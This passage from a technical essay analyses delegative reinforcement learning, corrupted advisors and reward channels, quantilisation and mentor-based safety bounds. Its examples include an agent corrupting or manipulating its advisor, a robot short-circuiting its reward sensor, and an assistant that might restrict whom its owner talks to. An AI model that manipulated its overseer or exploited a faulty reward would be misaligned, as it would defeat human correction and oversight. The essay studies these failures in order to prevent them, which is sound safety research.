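The advisor's exact probabilities matter much less in this case. If she gives collapse a probability of 0.1 and the average loss is 0.001, the loss in the world where the bridge collapses is at most 0.01. But if she is certain that the bridge will hold, neither corollary guarantees anything about the world where it collapses.

### When the advisor's probabilities are wrong

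Calibration is a condition on the agent's prior, so the agent can satisfy it even if the advisor is overconfident. The agent then inherits her mistakes. Suppose that only 40% of the bridges to which she gives a 0.9 probability of holding do hold. Crossing is worth 0.4 on average and staying is worth 0.5, but the agent crosses and so gets 0.1 less than it would by staying.

Poor calibration does harm only when it changes the decision. If 60% of those bridges hold, crossing is still right, even though the advisor is badly overconfident. But if the near bank gives 0.85 per round instead of 0.5, even a small error matters. If only 80% of such bridges hold, staying would be better, but she crosses because 0.9 is more than 0.85.

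A designer with a record of the advisor's past predictions might correct for this by having the agent use 0.6 wherever she believes 0.9. This helps with the decision, but the agent then learns less from her actions. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether she values the near bank at 0.5 or 0.8. Either way, she crosses a bridge that she thinks will hold with probability 0.9. Using the corrected probability of 0.6, the agent should cross for her if the value is 0.5 and stay if it is 0.8, but it can't tell which from watching her cross. It would have to see her at a bridge to which she gives 0.7, which she would cross only if she values the near bank at 0.5. Under Corollary 1 this problem doesn't arise, because the agent decides by the same beliefs that produced her action.

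It can also be hard to tell a mistaken belief from an unusual preference. An advisor who refuses to cross may think the bridge is weak, or she may like the near bank. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, study the general problem, in which a reward function and a planning algorithm together produce behaviour, and an observer sees only the behaviour. The agent doesn't need to separate the two explanations to decide at the bridge, since it should stay either way. The difference matters once an engineer certifies the bridge, because an advisor who feared a collapse would now cross, while one who likes the near bank would not. A Bayes-optimal agent can learn which explanation is right by delegating a similar decision after the inspection, provided that the advisor also knows the result and updates her beliefs by Bayes'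 rule.

### Whether the advisor's beliefs are the right standard

Kosoy defended this standard in April 2019, in a discussion of Michael Cohen's *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*. Cohen imagines an agent that correctly understands which observations are evidence of humanity's considered values. Such an agent could learn almost any utility function, so some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone is better off dead. There is a tiny but positive probability that cosmic rays flip exactly the bits in its memory that produce this sequence, so nobody can say that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. Cohen is willing to accept this particular risk, and wants to know what designers can aim for beyond long-run safety.

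One commenter suggested a bound of the kind common in learning theory, under which the agent is nearly optimal by a given time with a given high probability. Kosoy pointed to delegation theorems that limit the agent's total loss, and added that a designer can state the conditions on the advisor in terms of the advisor's beliefs instead of the true environment. The agent then achieves the highest expected utility according to those beliefs. Kosoy conceded that this is not as good as optimality in the true environment, but argued that building such an agent is the best possible strategy from the advisor's perspective.

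The argument works well when the advisor also decides whether to run the agent. She has no better probabilities than her own, and delegation lets her pass on what she knows without writing it all into a prior. The argument is less convincing for other people the agent affects. Someone who must cross the bridge after her may know that she is overconfident, and a guarantee based on her beliefs gives him no reason to follow her.

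The same discussion covered how often mistakes are reversible, which matters for Corollary 2. Kosoy proposed assuming that after any action by the advisor, the agent can still return to the best course within a limited time. Another participant replied that this is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy answered that most superficially reasonable actions have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption can hold approximately. This seems right for most of a translation bureau's letters, but one badly worded letter can permanently end a client relationship.

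### Avoidable corruption

A mistaken advisor still acts on her own values, but once she is corrupted, her apparent answers no longer reflect them. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists three ways this could happen: someone sabotages the channel that carries her answers, someone manipulates her, or another person takes her place. At the bureau, the assistant might install a rule that answers delegated letters in the owner's name, after which it would learn about the rule instead of the owner.

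The essay represents corruption as a set of histories. Once a history belongs to the set, every continuation does too, so corruption is permanent. Such an event is avoidable if some metapolicy meets two conditions:

1. Its expected utility approaches the best possible as t grows.
2. The probability of the event within the first D(t) rounds goes to zero, where D(t) grows faster than t.

For example, D(t) could be t^1.5. If t is 100, the agent has to avoid the event for 1,000 rounds, and the rounds after that carry only 0.005% of the weight. The bureau's rule is avoidable because the assistant can do excellent work without installing it. But if every influence on the owner's opinions counted as corruption, no useful assistant could avoid corruption, since the owner reads what it writes.

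The advisor must also avoid leading the agent into corruption while the agent is learning from her. To ensure this, the essay changes the reward function so that, from the moment of corruption, the reward is a constant equal to the lowest expected value that any policy could produce from that point. (The essay's formula omits a subtraction from 1 that the proofs require.) Before corruption, the advisor has to be β-rational for this modified reward, as if the agent would work against her from the moment she became corrupt.

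Suppose the owner's best expected value is 0.9 and the worst policy after installing the rule would give 0, so installing it counts as a loss of 0.9. With β at 100, she may install it at most exp(−90) times as often as she takes her most likely action, or about 10⁻³⁹. If the assistant would in fact continue to act sensibly and achieve 0.8, the actual loss would be only 0.1. Ordinary β-rationality would then allow her to install the rule about once for every 22,000 times she takes her most likely action.

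The essay concedes that this aversion to corruption is generally much too strong. By the time corruption occurs, the agent may have learned enough to detect it and continue without the advisor. Even an agent relying only on its prior would usually do better than the worst policy.

The modified reward makes the proof simple. After corruption, the reward is fixed at the worst case, so the corrupted advisor's actions no longer matter. The true reward can't be worse than this in expectation, so any policy does at least as well in the true universe as in the modified one. The modification also barely lowers the best achievable utility, because an avoiding policy exists. Suppose that policy has an expected utility of 0.9 and a 1% chance of corruption within the first 5t rounds. Its utility with the modified reward is at least 0.99 × (0.9 − exp(−5)), or about 0.884. The gap disappears as t grows,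 so a metapolicy that learns the modified universe also learns the true one.

### The brick objection

A commenter on *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objected that this definition of an avoidable event is nearly trivial for events that do no lasting damage. The commenter's example is being hit in the face with a brick before round 3. An agent could dodge in round 1, stand still in round 2 and be hit with certainty. The injury lowers utility by a share that vanishes as t grows, so the first condition holds. The agent also avoids the brick for one round, which the commenter treats as long enough to meet the second condition.

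But the commenter assumes D(t) grows more slowly than t, whereas the essay requires it to grow faster. An agent that is hit in round 2 therefore fails the second condition. The brick may still be avoidable, but only if a different policy would dodge in both rounds. If no policy could dodge it, it would not be avoidable, so the definition isn't empty.

The example shows a limit of the theorem, which guarantees only that the agent's utility approaches the best possible. An event is avoidable if some nearly optimal policy avoids it, but the agent may follow a different policy. A Bayes-optimal agent may therefore stand in the way of the brick whenever doing so barely reduces its utility. It might also manipulate its advisor once it has nothing left to learn from her. If the owner objects to manipulation in itself, the designer has to include that objection in the reward functions the agent considers.

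*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) instead proposes modifying an agent's rewards so that, for example, it has no incentive to change the probability of an event that worries its designer, or acts as though the event were impossible. An assistant that treats corruption as the worst outcome has a reason to do almost anything to prevent it, perhaps even restrict whom its owner may talk to. An indifferent assistant has no such reason, but it also won't protect her when someone tries to impersonate her.

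### Measuring loss by what the advisor avoids

Kosoy replaced this definition in November 2017. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* starts from the advisor's probabilities and calculates how bad she seems to consider each action:

L(a) = (1/β) · ln[(probability of her likeliest action) / (probability of a)]

The advisor's most likely action has an L of zero. If β is 100 and she refunds 73% of the time and refuses 27%, refusing has an L of about 0.01. An action she would never take has an infinite L. For a softmax advisor, L(a) equals the true loss, V − Q(a).

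Leaving corruption aside, the earlier definition in effect requires L(a) to be at least V − Q(a) for every action after every history. The revised version has a weaker third condition that applies only to totals. For any policy, the expected discounted sum of L over all rounds must be at least the expected discounted sum of V − Q, apart from a shortfall that goes to zero as t grows. So the advisor may underrate the loss from some actions if she overrates the loss from others leading up to them.

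This condition relaxes the rule that the owner's most likely action must always be exactly optimal. An agent that copies her most likely action in every round has a total L of zero, so the condition requires its total true loss to vanish as t grows. If t is 10,000 and her most likely answer is wrong for 100 letters, each losing at most one round's reward, the total loss is at most about 1% of utility. She can still qualify if the number of such letters grows only as the square root of t. An owner whose most likely answer is wrong for a fixed share of all letters, with a fixed loss of reward on each, fails the condition.

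Corruption no longer requires a modified reward. The advisor's behaviour may become arbitrary in corrupt histories, provided that every route into them includes an action she would never take. That action's infinite L covers any later loss, but an L of 1 is enough because utility lies between 0 and 1. With L = 1, the corrupting action must be at most exp(−β) times as likely as her most likely action. This is about as demanding as the original definition, because the third condition must hold for every policy, including one that does as much harm as possible after corruption.

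The revised version gains more when corruption is partial. Suppose that after some event the advisor underrates the loss from each action by at most δ. If m is the last round before this happens, it is sufficient that

Σ exp(−n/t) · [L(aₙ) − (V − Q(aₙ))] ≥ δ · exp(−(m + 1)/t) / (1 − exp(−1/t))

where the sum runs from n = 0 to m, and V and the Q values are those for the history at round n. (The printed formula omits the brackets around V − Q.) The left side is the extra aversion she has shown on the way to corruption. The right side is the discounted total of δ over all the rounds that follow.

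For example, the assistant's summaries might flatter certain clients, so that the owner slightly underrates the loss from giving them refunds. Let t be 1,000 and δ be 0.0001, which is a tenth of one round's reward. If a single action causes the change, its L must exceed its true loss by about 0.1. With β at 100, an otherwise harmless action of this kind may be at most exp(−10) times as likely as her most likely action, or about one in 22,000. If the change takes 100 small steps in quick succession, an extra aversion of about 0.001 to each step is enough. But if δ is 0.001, the total extra aversion needed is 1, the same as for complete corruption. This is reasonable, because an advisor who can ignore a whole round's reward can't guide everyday decisions.

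The bound on the average loss gains only one term, for the vanishing shortfall. The agent's rule changes more, because in the proof the agent compares its threshold with the average of L over its hypotheses instead of the average of V − Q. It therefore only has to predict what the advisor would do, without calculating the value of any action. This removes a large part of the computation, but it also means that the agent can do well while learning little about why the advisor chooses as she does.

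The new rule also keeps the agent away from corruption. If even one remaining hypothesis implies that the owner would never install the automatic rule, installing it has an infinite average loss, so the agent won't install it. This protection lasts only until the agent discards that hypothesis, which may happen early if that form of corruption is unlikely, even if it is serious.

### Whether avoiding corrupt states is enough

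In both versions, the agent deals with corruption by avoiding corrupt states. In a later online discussion, a critic doubted that this is much progress if the safety guarantee requires the agent never to explore anywhere it could exploit a faulty reward. Kosoy replied by asking whether an agent should explore a state in which someone has scrambled a person's brain to make her give high rewards. The critic agreed that it shouldn't, and raised two other worries.

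First, the agent needs hypotheses that correctly describe corruption. Kosoy doesn't consider this an extra burden, because any system capable enough to be dangerous must already model people in detail, including the advisor. The critic suspected that the prior would contain many more hypotheses for capable behaviour than for behaviour that is both capable and safe. Neither gave a formal argument. The critic's worry is more pressing for a designer with a short list of hypotheses, because the list may leave out the true form of corruption.

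Second, the advisor may not recognise a dangerous action. In the critic's example, an agent that makes paperclips has built a complicated gadget, and the advisor doesn't realise it is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy answered that a sensible advisor wouldn't use a device she doesn't understand, so an agent limited to what she might do wouldn't use it either. To keep this limit from ruling out every ambitious plan, the advisor could write out her reasoning in a diary before acting on anything complicated. The agent would then have to write an explanation of its own plan that she could have written and would find convincing.

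Kosoy doesn't think the diary is a sufficient defence, because the agent could give every argument for its plan and leave out those against it. The critic also asked whether the method offers any safety beyond having a person review every action. Kosoy answered that the current version mostly makes such a review less work, with a rather conservative reviewer. That is still useful, since nobody can check every action of a busy agent, but the method's protection is limited by the advisor's own caution.

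Kosoy also accepted that real corruption is a matter of degree and that a real advisor won't avoid all of it. She proposed limiting how far the agent's policy may depart from the advisor's, so that the agent accumulates corruption only slowly.

### Corrupted reward signals

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent whose reward signal may be false. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, and the agent sees only the observed one. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward, although the true reward there is low.

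They prove that if any pattern of true rewards and any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent can reduce its worst-case regret below half that of the worst possible agent. For example, if the robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, the reward for baking could be the corrupted one.

Limiting the corruption doesn't help by itself. Everitt and colleagues construct problems with few corrupt states, plenty of reward and no traps, in which an agent can still miss nearly all the available reward, even if it treats the reward signal purely as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward. The only evidence about a state's reward comes from that state, so the agent can't detect when the observed reward is falsely high.

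The agent needs a way to learn about one state while it is in another. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them is corrupt, and each shows the rewards of both. If both states show the same rewards, the agent can trust them, because they could only be wrong if both states were corrupt. More generally, the average regret goes to zero if the agent can observe each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states when at most q are corrupt. With three corrupt states, for example, observations from seven states are enough for a majority vote. This result assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which rules out traps.

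Learning from human actions is a borderline case, because an action mainly shows how the person compares the states she can reach from where she is. In one example, a person and an agent share an environment with two states, and the person prefers the first. In the second state, the agent systematically misreads her action as a wish to stay. In the first state, her actions don't affect what happens next, so they provide no evidence. If the agent considers corruption less likely than a real preference for the second state, it stays there forever and has the maximum regret.

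Delegation would solve this example if the agent starts in the first state. The advisor would choose for the agent whether to stay or move, and she would stay, so the agent would learn her preference before it reached the state where it misreads her. If the agent starts in the second state, corruption is present from the beginning and can't be avoided, so Kosoy's theorem doesn't apply. Everitt and colleagues' approach would then require independent evidence. At the bureau, someone could phone the owner to check whether the answers under her name are hers.

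When no such evidence is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation. The agent explores every state, then chooses at random among those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, rather than picking the highest. If at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt and good ones are plentiful, this limits the average regret to about 0.06. They tested the method in a grid of 25 tiles, which included some good tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. They averaged the results over 100 runs of a million steps each.

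| Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The quantilising agent did far better on average, but its true reward varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.32). It sometimes chose the corrupt tile and stayed there. That is hard to accept if the tile represents something irreversible, such as permanent control over the owner's answers. An advisor who avoids the tile is then much more valuable than a random choice.

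An agent may also be able to detect corruption from the pattern of rewards. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) shows that an agent can solve the problem if the corruption is sufficiently "spiky", roughly meaning that false rewards stand out sharply from those of nearby states. The paper's algorithm identifies the corrupt states, after which any common reinforcement learning method can find the best policy. A short-circuited sensor could well produce such a spike, but months of slightly flattering summaries probably would not, because the owner's answers would change gradually.

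## Weaker advisors when the reward is visible

An agent that can see a trustworthy reward needs much less from its advisor. Suppose that in the three-button example red is fatal, and the advisor presses blue and green equally often. An agent that sees only a blank screen can learn from her to avoid red, but it can never learn which of the other two buttons is good. Each press earns a reward either in the universe where blue is good or in the one where green is good, so the agent's utilities in the two universes add up to at most 1, and in at least one of them it gets half or less. If the screen shows the reward, the agent can learn which button is good by pressing blue once.

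The hidden-reward theorem assumes an advisor whose most frequent action is always optimal. Kosoy's October 2017 post on a "merely sane" advisor requires only that the advisor avoid traps and sometimes act well, but it lets the agent see the reward and considers only environments with finitely many states. The 2019 paper on delegative reinforcement learning develops the same idea into an explicit algorithm, with bounds that show how much the advisor's quality matters.

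### What a sane advisor has to do

The definition compares actions by their value in the very long run. For each state and action, take the best value the agent can still achieve after that action, and let the time scale t grow without limit. An action is safe if no other action in that state has a higher limit. In the three-button example, the limit is 1 for both the good and the idle button, because one wasted round stops mattering, and 0 for the fatal one. Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

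1. Every action she might take is safe.
2. With probability above ε, she takes an action that is optimal for all sufficiently large t.

An advisor who presses the good button 6% of the time and the idle one 94% of the time is ε-sane for ε = 0.05 but not β-rational for any β.

But ε-sanity is stricter about traps, which a sane advisor must have no chance of choosing. A softmax advisor gives every action some probability, so she isn't ε-sane for any ε if there is a trap within reach. The same is true of an owner who presses a wrong key once in a thousand times. The definition of a trap is also broad, and includes a decision that lowers the reward in every later round from 0.90 to 0.89.

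The two versions of the definition differ slightly. Kosoy's 2017 version allows the action in the second condition to be nearly optimal and lets the advisor's behaviour depend on the whole history. In the 2019 version, the advisor's behaviour depends only on the current state.

### The 2019 algorithm

The designer supplies N hypotheses, each consisting of a rule for how the environment moves between states and a policy for the advisor. The reward is a known function of the state and is the same under every hypothesis. The designer also chooses an interval length T and a cutoff η. The algorithm in Kosoy's 2019 paper then works as follows:

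1. Give each hypothesis a probability of 1/N.
2. At the start of each interval, pick one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities. For the next T rounds, follow a policy that is optimal if that hypothesis is true.
3. Before each action, check every remaining hypothesis. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take this action in this state, delegate instead.
4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and the advisor's action if there was one. Discard every hypothesis whose probability is below η, and rescale the rest.
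5. If this removes the hypothesis picked in step 2, take any action that all the remaining hypotheses allow until the interval ends. If there is no such action, delegate.

As long as the true hypothesis remains, the agent acts alone only in ways the real advisor might act. The advisor never enters a trap, so the agent doesn't either.

The three buttons fit this scheme if the state includes the reward shown on the screen. The biased advisor from the earlier comparison of delegation rules presses the idle button 60% of the time and the good one 40%. Whichever hypothesis the agent picks first, the button it would press is fatal under two others, so it delegates. If the advisor presses green and the screen shows 0, green must be idle, because she would never press the fatal button. One of red and blue is then good and the other fatal, so the agent won't try either until it has seen her press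 one.

The agent therefore delegates until the advisor's first good press, which takes 2.5 delegations on average. With t at 1,000, intervals of six rounds and a cutoff of 10%, the agent loses at most about 1% of its utility, including any rounds it spends pressing the idle button while waiting for an interval to end. With the same advisor but a hidden reward, Lemma A's rule earned only 0.27.

Step 3 tests for a probability of exactly zero. If a hypothesis gives the advisor a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing the fatal button, the agent treats pressing it as permitted. If the designer lists hypotheses with softmax advisors, which give every action a positive probability, the agent never delegates and may enter a trap. The hypotheses therefore have to assign zero probability to actions the advisor would never take, but if the advisor takes one of those actions by mistake even once, the true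 hypothesis is eliminated.

The definition also requires the advisor to be sane in every state, including states she would hardly ever reach herself. If the agent takes 100 actions in a row, each of which she would take 1% of the time, the probability that she would have followed the same path is 10⁻²⁰⁰. Her judgement may be poor in the resulting state, even though she might have taken each step.

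### Where the reward comes from

Since every hypothesis uses the same reward function, the agent has nothing to learn about the goal. If the designer can't write the goal down, someone has to give the agent a reward it can observe, such as a mark out of ten from the bureau's owner after each letter. The theorem limits how often the agent delegates but not how often she has to give marks. At 5,000 letters a year, marking could easily take more of her time than answering the delegated letters.

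An agent that can see its reward might also corrupt it. Kosoy's 2017 post handles this by dividing the states into corrupt and uncorrupt ones. In uncorrupt states, the advisor must be sane and must never take an action that could lead to a corrupt state. There must also be a nearly optimal action that is certain to avoid corruption. The regret bound is then of the same order as before, provided that any two hypotheses assign the same reward to any history that is uncorrupt under both.

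Kosoy concedes in the post that this is still unrealistic for people, since the advisor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe. The requirement also rules out using the agent to prevent catastrophes that the advisor can't. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2019), separate results by Kosoy cover agents that can prevent such catastrophes. The 2019 paper includes neither those results nor the treatment of corruption.

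### How the regret depends on the advisor and the list

Kosoy states the bounds in terms of the discount factor γ, which is the weight of each round relative to the one before. Here γ = exp(−1/t), so 1 − γ is about 1/t when t is large. Let |A| be the number of actions, and let m be roughly the number of rounds' reward that a recoverable mistake can lose, averaged over the hypotheses. The average regret, on the scale where utility lies between 0 and 1, is at most a constant times

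ηN + m/T + √[(1−γ) T ln N / η] + (1−γ) T ln N · (1/ε + |A|) / η²

The term ηN covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. The term m/T covers the loss from ending an interval in a worse position than the best policy would have reached. This loss shrinks if the agent changes plans less often. The square root covers the rewards lost while the agent follows a wrong hypothesis that the observed rewards have not yet shown to be wrong. The last term comes from delegation, because the proof treats any interval that contains a delegation as if all its reward could be lost.

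Longer intervals reduce m/T but increase the last two terms, and a higher cutoff reduces the last two terms but increases ηN. If T grows as (1−γ)^(−1/4) and η falls as (1−γ)^(1/4), all four terms shrink at the same rate, so the regret is of order (1−γ)^(1/4). Measured in single rewards, the regret is of order t^(3/4), compared with t^(2/3) for the hidden-reward theorem when β grows in proportion to t.

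The proof that delegation becomes rare resembles the one for Lemma A. When the agent wants to take an action but delegates instead, the advisor takes that action more than ε of the time under hypotheses with a total probability of at least η, and never takes it under others whose total probability is also at least η. Her answer therefore provides information of order ηε on average. Since the initial uncertainty is only ln N, this limits the number of delegations to order (1−γ)^(−1/4), or t^(1/4). If t grows by a factor of 10,000, this limit grows tenfold, while the hidden-reward limit of order t^(2/3) grows by a factor of 464.

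The limit on delegations holds only with high probability. In the remaining cases the agent may have discarded the truth, and the theorem doesn't rule out the agent delegating forever.

The following table shows how the limits change for the worst hypothesis on the list, which is what matters to a designer who doesn't know which one is true.

| Change | Limit on regret | Limit on delegations |
|---|---|---|
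| Twice as many hypotheses | multiplied by a little over 2.8 | multiplied by a little over 2.8 |
| Half the ε | multiplied by at most 1.19 | multiplied by at most 1.68 |
| Twice as many actions | multiplied by at most 1.19 | multiplied by at most 1.68 |
| Twice the time scale t | multiplied by 0.84 | multiplied by 1.19 |

The length of the list affects the regret limit far more than the advisor's skill does. Replacing an advisor who is right 10% of the time with one who is right 1% of the time multiplies the limit by at most 1.8, whereas making the list ten times as long multiplies it by more than 30. The regret still vanishes if the advisor becomes less reliable as t grows, provided that ε falls more slowly than 1/t. If ε is t^(−1/2), for instance, the regret falls only as t^(−1/8).

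These comparisons don't give absolute sizes, because Kosoy proves that a constant exists without giving its value. The bounds also require finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and a discount fixed in advance. The 2017 post extends learnability to a countably infinite list of hypotheses, but doesn't give a rate. The number of states doesn't appear in the regret bound, although Plaut and colleagues write that the bound grows linearly with it. However, m may well be larger in a larger environment.

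### Whether the theorem assumes a way back

Michael Cohen doubted that the 2017 result covers traps. In a comment on Kosoy's post, he quoted the assumption that every state is reachable from the starting state, with any others discarded. He objected that this might leave only one state, and that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic environments, where the agent can get from any state to any other.

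The line he quoted assumes much less than that. It appears in a proof about corruption and removes only states that the agent can't reach under any policy, so removing them can't change any policy's utility. It doesn't require that the agent be able to return to states it has left. The two-world example is not ergodic, because the agent can't leave the trap, but the theorem covers it as long as the advisor never takes the fatal action. Cohen later seems to have accepted this reading, since *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes the setting of Kosoy's 2019 paper as non-ergodic.

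Cohen also questioned the post's claim that standard regret bounds apply only when learning is divided into episodes. He was right, because other bounds instead assume no traps.

### A counterexample for arbitrary environments

Kosoy expected the results to extend well beyond finite sets of states, but not to every environment. She later constructed a counterexample with three actions, which can be pictured as decisions at a new translation bureau. Each day before it opens, the bureau trains its staff in either legal or medical translation. It can open only once, and if it opens after 100 days, it has customers for the next 100 days and none after that.

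All the customers want legal work in one universe and medical work in the other. The chance of a reward on each open day equals the share of training days spent on the matching subject. The best policy is to train only in that subject and open after about 0.69t days, which gives a utility of 0.25.

The advisor knows which subject is right and when to open, but on each training day she tosses a coin to choose the subject. One wrong day out of 100 lowers the chance of a reward by one percentage point on each of 100 open days, so the expected loss is one day's reward, no worse than pressing the idle button once. She also makes the right choice half the time, so she is sane by any natural extension of the definition.

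The agent still can't learn from her. Until the bureau opens, the agent sees the same coin tosses in both universes and no rewards, and afterwards it can't change the training. Whatever it does, its utilities in the two universes add up to at most 0.25, so in one of them it loses at least half of what it could have had, even on a longer time scale.

This example can't arise with a fixed, finite set of states, because such a set can't record the exact share of training days over an ever longer period. A β-rational advisor would also solve the problem, since she would have to choose the right subject more often than the wrong one, and the agent could notice the difference over a long training period. Kosoy considered a condition on sane advisors that would rule out small losses that take effect much later, but thought it might be too strict.

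It is therefore not enough for a designer to check that the advisor avoids disasters. When a result builds up from many small choices, as in training, hiring or building a reputation, the reward may become visible too late to be useful.

### Guarantees that compare the agent with a mentor

Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy. If the agent only needs to do about as well as the person it asks, here called the mentor, the designer can assume less about the mentor. In the table, T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state.

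| Result | Does the agent see the reward? | What it assumes about the mentor | Limit on asking | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | yes | she avoids traps and is sometimes optimal | order t^(1/4), with high probability | best possible policy |
| Cohen and Hutter | yes | her policy is on a countable list | probability goes to zero | at least the mentor, in the limit |
| Plaut and colleagues (2024) | no | her policy belongs to a known, learnable class and carries over to similar situations | order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to a logarithm | mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe |
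| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | no | the same | order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | mentor's total reward |

Cohen and Hutter study an agent that plans for the worst. It keeps its most probable models of the world, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward under any of these models is as high as possible. Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 6% and 4%. A familiar action has an expected reward of 0.5 under all of them, while an untried one has an expected reward of 0.9 under the first two and zero under the others. With a 95% threshold, the agent keeps three models and chooses the familiar action. With an 85% threshold, it keeps only two and tries the new one.

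To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random from its current beliefs. It calculates how well that mentor would do in that world, and defers to her if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor while the probability of asking goes to zero. The environment can depend on the whole history, as in Kosoy's 2017 formalism for hidden rewards.

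They assume nothing about the mentor's safety, so their main safety result depends on what the mentor has already done. For a suitable set of world-models and enough pessimism, the agent will with high probability never cause an event of a given kind before the mentor does. The designer doesn't have to specify the event, which helps when nobody can list everything that might go wrong at the bureau. But if the owner sends confidential files to the wrong client even once, the guarantee no longer covers that mistake.

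The performance result is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current situation. An agent that is already in a trap can therefore meet the standard. The method is intractable in general, because the agent must maintain beliefs over a huge class of world-models.

Plaut and colleagues use neither the reward nor these beliefs. They need assumptions about the mentor's policy because small risks add up. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that catastrophe is unavoidable in general. Their proof treats situations as points on a line divided into sections, each with its own correct action. An answer in one section gives no information about the others.

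Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections receive no question, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. If each wrong action causes a catastrophe with an average probability of 0.000025, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, while the mentor would have been certain to avoid it.

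If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, the agent can solve the problem by asking two kinds of question. It asks in a fixed share of rounds, chosen at random, to learn which policy in the class the mentor follows. It also asks whenever its proposed action has no precedent in a similar enough situation. The random questions keep the number of wrong actions low, and the similarity check limits the harm from each wrong action.

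The share of random questions follows directly from the settings that Plaut and colleagues choose. For a million rounds it is:

| Dimensions needed to describe a situation | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

The assistant would also have to ask about unfamiliar situations, in addition to these questions. Describing a client's letter probably takes far more than ten dimensions, so the assistant would be asking most of the time for many years. Plaut and colleagues say that the bounds are only barely sublinear when n is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that providing a record of past decisions at the start could considerably reduce the number of questions.

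Their agent never sees a reward, so the reward can't affect what it does. The 2025 guarantee therefore holds for every reward function, as long as an action the mentor takes in one state has similar effects when the agent takes it in a similar state. But the agent has no basis for correcting the mentor's mistakes. To do better than the mentor, an agent needs more evidence about the goal, either from a visible reward or from a model of how her mistakes relate to her values.

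The agent also has to measure similarity correctly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to perfectly detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is a major open problem. For example, a refund request may differ from a familiar one only by a sentence mentioning a lawyer, and the assistant has to recognise it as a new situation.

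## What a principal's choice to delegate reveals

The agents discussed so far learn from what an advisor does after a decision reaches her. The business partner who watches the bureau's owner sort her letters can learn only from whether she delegates each one.

### A choice between two gambles

The owner can't be sure how a piece of work will turn out, whoever does it. Keeping it is one gamble and handing it over is another. If she is rational, she delegates when

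(expected utility if the delegate decides) − (expected utility if she decides) > c

Both expectations use her own beliefs. The number c is the value she places on deciding herself, minus the value of the time she saves by delegating. It is negative for an owner who is glad to be rid of the task.

Suppose the bureau translates leaflets for a hospital, and the owner can either translate a leaflet herself or send it to a careful but slow specialist. She cares about safety, meaning that the leaflet contains no harmful error, and about speed, meaning that it arrives by the deadline. Safety is worth w to her and speed is worth 1 − w. She believes that the specialist's leaflet will be safe with probability 0.9 and on time with probability 0.4. For her own work, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8. Her expected utilities are

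- delegating: 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.5w
- keeping: 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.2w

If c is zero, she delegates when 0.7w exceeds 0.4, so the partner learns that w is above 0.57 if she delegates and below 0.57 if she keeps the leaflet. The threshold depends heavily on what he assumes about her.

| Partner's assumption | What delegation implies |
|---|---|
| Control is worth nothing, and she rates the specialist's safety at 0.9 | w is above 0.57 |
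| Control is worth 0.1 | w is above 0.71 |
| She rates the specialist's safety at only 0.7 | w is above 0.80 |
| Control is worth 0.1 and she rates his safety at 0.7 | impossible for any w |

If the partner makes the assumptions in the last row and then sees her delegate, he should conclude that she made a mistake or that one of his assumptions is wrong. Her opinion of herself matters as much as her opinion of the specialist. If she thought her own leaflets were safe with probability 0.8, she would also delegate only when w was above 0.80.

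More observations narrow the range. Suppose a second specialist offers a safety of 0.8 and a speed of 0.5. If c is zero, she would delegate to him when w is above 0.60. If she delegates when only the first specialist is available and keeps the work when only the second is, w must lie between 0.57 and 0.60. But if control is worth 0.1 to her, the same two choices put w between 0.71 and 0.80. The partner gets a narrow range of w for each value of c, but still doesn't know c.

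To learn about c, the partner needs a choice in which w makes no difference. Suppose the owner believes a freelancer is better than her by 0.05 on both safety and speed. Delegating then gains 0.05 whatever w is, so if she keeps the leaflet anyway, control must be worth more than 0.05 to her. When a delegate is far better on both counts, almost any owner would delegate, so he learns very little from seeing her do so.

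### Delegation as noisy evidence

If the observer treats each choice as a strict inequality, a single careless choice can rule out a value of w for good. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, instead treat many kinds of behaviour as noisy choices from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options. Their examples include demonstrating a task, correcting a robot's movement and switching it off. Delegation isn't among their examples, but it fits their method, in which the observer decides what the options were and then links each one to the outcomes it leads to. Here the options are keeping the task and delegating it, and each leads to the outcomes that the owner expects from it.

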